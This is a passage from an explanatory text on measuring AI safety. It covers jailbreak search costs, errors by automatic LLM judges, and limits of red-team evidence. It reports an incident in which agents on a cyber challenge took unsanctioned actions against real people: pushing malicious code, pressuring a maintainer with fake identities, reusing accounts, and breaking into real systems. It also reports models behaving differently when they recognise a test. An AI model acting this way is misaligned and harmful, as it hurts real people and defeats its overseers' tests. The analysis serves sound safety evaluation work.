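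These figures are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is safe. The longest runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about three minutes each, which would deter few attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open models, with at most ten attempts per request. Their measure also leaves out the attacker's skill and time, which can matter more than computation. An LLM judge again decided whether an attack had succeeded.

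### Judge errors in safety tests

Large searches need automatic judges because people can't read millions of responses. But when real failures are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false even if it makes few mistakes. Suppose a search produces a million responses, 100 of them harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 1,090 alarms, and only 90 will be real. People could check all the alarms in about 18 hours, at a minute each, but they would still not see the ten harmful responses that the judge passed.

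A search that keeps the responses the judge scores as most harmful can also increase the share of false alarms, because it selects for the judge's mistakes as well as real failures. Optimising a translation for a metric exploits the metric's errors in the same way.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared automatic judges with people on model responses to attacks. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and screened the responses with one automatic judge. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The team labelled about a third of these and hired people to label the rest. The team then reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

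The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps their percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also reports that low scores were the most common. If so, only 22% of the responses flagged by the screening judge were harmful.

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was between 50% and 60%. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. On plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, and when all but one had misjudged a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too.

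People labelled only responses that the screening judge had flagged, so the test can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. It also left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so judges that did no better than a coin flip here may do better on ordinary outputs. All four judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The labels measured willingness to help, so a response with useless instructions still counted as harmful.

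The findings are more worrying for searches, because they produce this kind of difficult response. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request appeared to have the highest success rate, but it had the lowest once the team corrected for false alarms. A researcher who trusted the judge would have reported progress in finding failures, when the attack had mostly found responses that the judge wrongly counted as failures.

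Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before concluding that an attack succeeded. If 22% of flags are correct and the judge's mistakes are independent, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one is correct. But similar responses may all trigger the same mistake, so people should read a sample of the flagged responses.

Finding the harmful responses that the judge missed is harder. In the example with a million responses, people could read 3,000 that the judge passed and find none harmful. By the rule of three, the rest could still contain up to about 1,000 harmful responses.

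### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Real failures can also turn up in tests designed for other purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked AI agents, models that can take many steps on their own, to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

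| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If we treat the runs as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of 8% (10 of 122) is roughly 4% to 15%. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate is 21% (9 of 43), with an interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The other five models had no failures, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

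Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained effort. The 10 runs therefore provide less information about how often such failures occur than 10 independent failures would.

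The percentages also apply only to unusual conditions. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI cautions that it can't say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed a much larger sample, 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs, and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one in 47,000, but the models could reach the internet only because of a faulty set-up. The two rates describe different situations, so neither is the rate at which such models misbehave in general.

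The AISI runs are much better evidence that the behaviour is possible. One confirmed case shows this whatever the sample size, and it gave AISI good reason to restrict internet access and monitor its tests as they run.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

Red teaming that finds no successful attack doesn't show that none exists. A thousand hours of testing may find an attack that a hundred hours would miss, and in Feng and colleagues' tests the success rate kept rising with further attempts. A developer who reports that no attack worked should therefore also report how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, what tools they had and how much computation they used. Without these details, readers can't tell whether two companies that report the same result did similar amounts of testing.

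Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly against their instructions. A larger test would not correct for this. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test queries and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 10% provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so three million clean results would put an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 100,000 instead of one in a million.

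A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, which can be just as serious. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, the prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 correctly worked out that it was on the live internet and noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An older model recognised that its targets were real and attacked anyway, while the newest one stopped. AISI is also unsure how far its agents believed they were in a fictional test. Such cases make it hard to tell whether a model would have behaved better outside a test or whether it will someday mistake a real situation for one.

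### The case for average-case testing

Random samples of ordinary use are still necessary, because searching for failures is a poor way to compare systems. Wang and colleagues point out that the failures found by attacks are often specific to one model and hard to measure on a common scale. If testers find 40 failures in one chatbot and 60 in another, the second may be less safe, or the testers may have been luckier with it. Giving both chatbots the same random sample of users' questions avoids this problem.

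Common mistakes can also do more harm in total than rare disasters. Suppose chatbot A gives a dangerous answer once in a million times and a mildly misleading one 1% of the time, while chatbot B never gives a dangerous answer but gives a mildly misleading one 3% of the time. Over 10 million answers, A would give about 10 dangerous answers and 100,000 misleading ones, and B would give about 300,000 misleading ones. Which chatbot is worse depends on how serious the two kinds of error are, but a search for the worst failures would find only A's dangerous answers.

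Developers who look only at the worst cases may also make a system less useful without noticing. A search for harmful answers will find nothing wrong with a chatbot that refuses every request, but testing it on a random sample of ordinary requests would reveal the problem almost immediately.

A random sample can reveal failures that nobody thought to search for, provided they aren't too rare. Someone who carefully reads 3,000 randomly chosen outputs has a 95% chance of seeing any given mistake that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 outputs.
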